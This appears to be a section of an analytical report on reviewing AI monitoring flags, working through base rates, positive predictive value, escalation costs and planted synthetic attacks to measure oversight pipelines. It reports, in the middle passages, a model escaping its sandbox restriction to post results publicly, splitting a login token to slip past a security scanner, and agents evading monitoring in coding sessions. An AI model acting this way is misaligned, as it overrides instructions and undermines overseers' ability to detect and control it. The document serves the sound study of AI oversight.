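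At that base rate, the queue in the running example would have a PPV of about 0.08%, or roughly one attack in 1,200 cases. This is far below the 1% break-even point.

If the monitor catches only a share s of cases, the limit on the base rate rises to 3 / (s × n). That is 1 in 9 million for a monitor that catches 90% of cases and 1 in a million for one that catches 10%. OpenAI acknowledged that it couldn't yet confidently measure how much its monitor misses in real traffic. If an agent knew how to evade the monitor completely, the record would put no limit on how often it attacked.

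However, missed attacks don't make the flags more likely to be real. The record suggests that at most about 1 session in 10 million produces a correct top-level flag, whatever the monitor's sensitivity. In the running example, 1,000 harmless transcripts per 10 million also reach the queue, so the PPV could be at most about 0.1%. A company that suspects its monitor is missing attacks should improve the monitor or search the unflagged transcripts, since escalating more of the existing flags would do little to find those attacks.

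The calculation also assumes that sessions are independent and that the future resembles the past. Both assumptions are doubtful. Thousands of agents can be copies of one model, so if that model were inclined to scheme, many of its sessions might be affected at once. Suppose the 30 million sessions came from five models, none of which schemed. The sessions would provide a lot of evidence about those five models, but the 95% upper limit on the chance that a sixth model schemes would still be 45%, because (1 − 0.45)^5 is about 5%.

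Things can change quickly. Four months after the reassuring figures, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported that the company had paused internal access to a new model built to work for long periods. OpenAI had told the model to post some results only to Slack, but the model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox (the restricted environment it ran in) and posted them publicly on GitHub. In another case, it split a login token in two so that a security scanner wouldn't recognise it. OpenAI doesn't give these cases a severity level, and they look more like excessive persistence than scheming. But OpenAI's earlier models had usually stopped when they ran into such restrictions.

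The next table shows what happens if the company escalates or dismisses the whole queue from 1,000,000 transcripts at three possible base rates. As before, C is one day and L is 99 days.

| True base rate | PPV of the queue | Cost of escalating all | Cost of dismissing all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 7.5% | 100 days | about 800 days |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.8% | 100 days | about 80 days |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 0.08% | 100 days | about 8 days |

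Escalating everything wastes at most 100 days, while dismissing everything could lose 800. A company that thinks all three rates are equally likely should escalate, since dismissing would lose about 296 days on average.

The 99-day figure may also be too low for the rarest cases. A model that schemes could do far more damage than one that breaks a rule to finish a task. At a PPV of 0.08%, escalating is worthwhile if missing a real case is more than about 1,200 times as bad as investigating a harmless one. This may well be true for an agent sabotaging the next model's training.

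Reading the transcript first usually takes less work. If a reviewer who is 95% accurate finds a transcript suspicious, a 0.08% chance of an attack rises to about 1.5%, which is above the original break-even point. A low PPV for the queue therefore justifies reading flagged transcripts before escalating, rather than leaving them unread.

### What counts as a real case

A PPV is meaningful only if everyone agrees on what makes a flag correct. Many of OpenAI's roughly 1,000 moderate-severity alerts came from red-teaming, in which staff deliberately provoke bad behaviour to test the safeguards. The monitor was right to flag these, but they were not attacks. Suppose that 500 of the 1,000 were correctly detected tests and that 100 of the other 500 were genuine misbehaviour (both numbers are invented). The PPV could then be any of three figures:

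| Treatment of the tests | Calculation | PPV |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as real | 600 / 1,000 | 60% |
| Count them as false alarms | 100 / 1,000 | 10% |
| Leave them out | 100 / 500 | 20% |

The 20% figure is most useful to reviewers if the software removes known tests before the flags reach them. If reviewers also see the tests and can't recognise them, the chance that any one flag is genuine misbehaviour is 10%.

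Anthropic's review of its contractors' conversations raises the same problem. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters that stop Claude from helping with biological weapons were off for eleven months on the platforms where contractors give feedback on its answers. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search the conversations, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate red-teaming, which left 62 from other sources.

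Staff read those 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. A handful of the conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses, but none showed clearly concerning misuse, so none of the 92 flags was real by that standard. Many of the 1,197 flags may still have been correct if "real" means any conversation about dangerous biology.

Dismissing every flag that has an innocent label would be risky. If a reviewer finds nothing concerning in 30 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts, there could still be about 35 concerning ones among the rest, by the same reasoning as the rule of three. According to The Next Web, Anthropic admitted that before April 2026 one of its vendors could probably have hired someone with bad intentions, and that a red-teaming job would have given that person the access they needed.

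Lesser misbehaviour changes the figures even more. Agents severely evaded monitoring in about 2% of real coding sessions. If the monitor and filter in the running example were equally good at detecting this, 99.4% of the flags that reached the queue would be correct. But the queue would receive more than 16,000 of these flags per million transcripts, with the 8 attacks somewhere among them. A company should therefore keep separate figures and a separate break-even point for each kind of behaviour. If overlooking a minor breach is only as bad as investigating a false alarm, the break-even probability for that kind of flag is 50%, not 1%.

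The base rate also depends on which transcripts are counted. Anthropic's first scan for cybersecurity incidents covered only cybersecurity tests and found one per 47,000 transcripts. A wider search found one per 120 million, a rate about 2,500 times lower, mostly because that search included a huge amount of activity in which such an incident was unlikely. A reviewer looking at a flag from a cybersecurity test should use the rate for cybersecurity tests.

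### What synthetic attacks can and can't measure

A company can measure how well each stage of the system works by planting synthetic attacks in its ordinary traffic. It records the share that the monitor flags, the share of those that pass the filter, and the share of those that reviewers escalate. Multiplying these by the share of traffic the monitor reads gives the fraction of attacks that the whole system catches. For example, if the monitor reads all traffic, 81% of attacks reach the queue and reviewers escalate 70% of those, the system would catch about 57%.

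But the company can't estimate the base rate from planted attacks, because it decides how many to plant. If it plants 50 and reviewers escalate 40, it learns nothing about how often agents attack on their own. Planted attacks do give it a better upper limit on that rate. If this system had found no attacks in 30 million sessions, the limit would be 3 / (0.57 × 30 million), or about 1 in 5.7 million.

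GovAI recommends that companies publish most of the figures this calculation needs. It asks for the shares of synthetic attacks that reach and pass human review, the fraction of activity monitored in each kind of deployment, and the time between an attack and its detection. It also wants synthetic attacks to resemble real ones, since otherwise the measured shares mean little. That resemblance is hard to guarantee when nobody has seen a real attack of the kind that matters most. OpenAI has offered different evidence, saying that its monitor flagged every interaction employees had reported themselves. GovAI objects that employees may notice only the obvious cases.

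Nobody outside the companies knows how well human reviewers would catch planted failures. Apollo Research has planted failures in real agents' transcripts to test automated reviewers at Anthropic and OpenAI, but Pistillo and colleagues found no published equivalent for the people who review the monitors' flags. They propose planting flaws throughout agents' work and reporting the share that both monitors and people miss. American medical laboratories already have to take a similar test, processing samples whose results the regulator knows and they do not. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that outside evaluators working inside a company could check whether flags reach the right reviewers quickly enough. METR's pilot of this approach mainly covered the monitors' coverage and accuracy. The findings may also go out of date quickly, because companies keep changing their monitoring.

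A company can estimate the PPV without knowing the base rate by fully investigating a random sample of flags. If the PPV of a queue were 7.5%, 50 random cases would contain no attacks only about 2% of the time, so finding none in 50 would be good evidence that the PPV is lower. By the rule of three, 300 investigations with no attack would put the PPV below about 1%. At 50 a week, that would take six weeks.

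The sample is too small to test for much lower probabilities, since showing that a PPV is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 investigations. The result also depends on investigators recognising attacks. If they recognise only half, they would find nothing in 50 cases about 15% of the time at a PPV of 7.5%, so finding nothing would be much weaker evidence of a low PPV.

### Displaying an uncertain figure

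If the base rate could be anywhere between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 100,000, printing "7.5%" beside the queue would be misleading. A company could show the uncertainty in several ways:

| Display | Example |
|---|---|
| Range | Between 1 in 1,200 and 1 in 13 of these cases are attacks |
| Break-even base rate | Escalating is worthwhile if at least 1 in 800,000 transcripts contains an attack |
| Ranking | This is the 4th most suspicious of 108 cases |

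The range is the fullest description of what the company knows, but a reviewer can't use it to decide whether to escalate, because the 1% break-even point lies inside it. Reviewers can believe whichever end suits them, such as the low end if they want to finish early or the high end if they are anxious. The display should at least show the base rate behind each end, so that nobody mistakes the middle of the range for a best estimate.

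Someone who doesn't know how common attacks are only has to judge whether they are more common than the break-even base rate, above which a flag is worth escalating. The monitor and filter together multiply the odds of an attack by 8,100, and escalation needs odds of 1 to 99, so the break-even odds before any flag are 1 to (99 × 8,100), or about 1 in 800,000. If missing an attack is 999 times as bad as a false alarm instead of 99 times, the break-even rate is about 1 in 8 million.

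Whether the base rate is above the break-even point is easier to judge than the exact rate, but the break-even point still depends on the figures for the monitor and filter. If the filter passes 10% of the monitor's false flags instead of 1%, the break-even base rate rises to about 1 in 80,000. It is also awkward to ask a reviewer the same question a hundred times a week. The head of the safety team could answer it once and turn the answer into a rule about which flags to escalate.

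Ranking cases by suspicion doesn't require a base rate, so it suits a team with fixed hours, but it doesn't show reviewers where to stop. The most suspicious case in a harmless queue still comes first, and a reviewer could easily mistake a high rank for a high probability. If the queue mixes different kinds of behaviour, the ranking should also account for how much harm each kind could do. Otherwise, common rule-breaking will push rare attacks down the list.

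It is probably best to give reviewers a ranked queue with clear instructions on how far down to read and when to escalate, and to give the range and the break-even base rate to whoever writes those instructions. That person should reconsider the instructions whenever the company starts using a new model, because a long record of harmless sessions with the old model may no longer apply.
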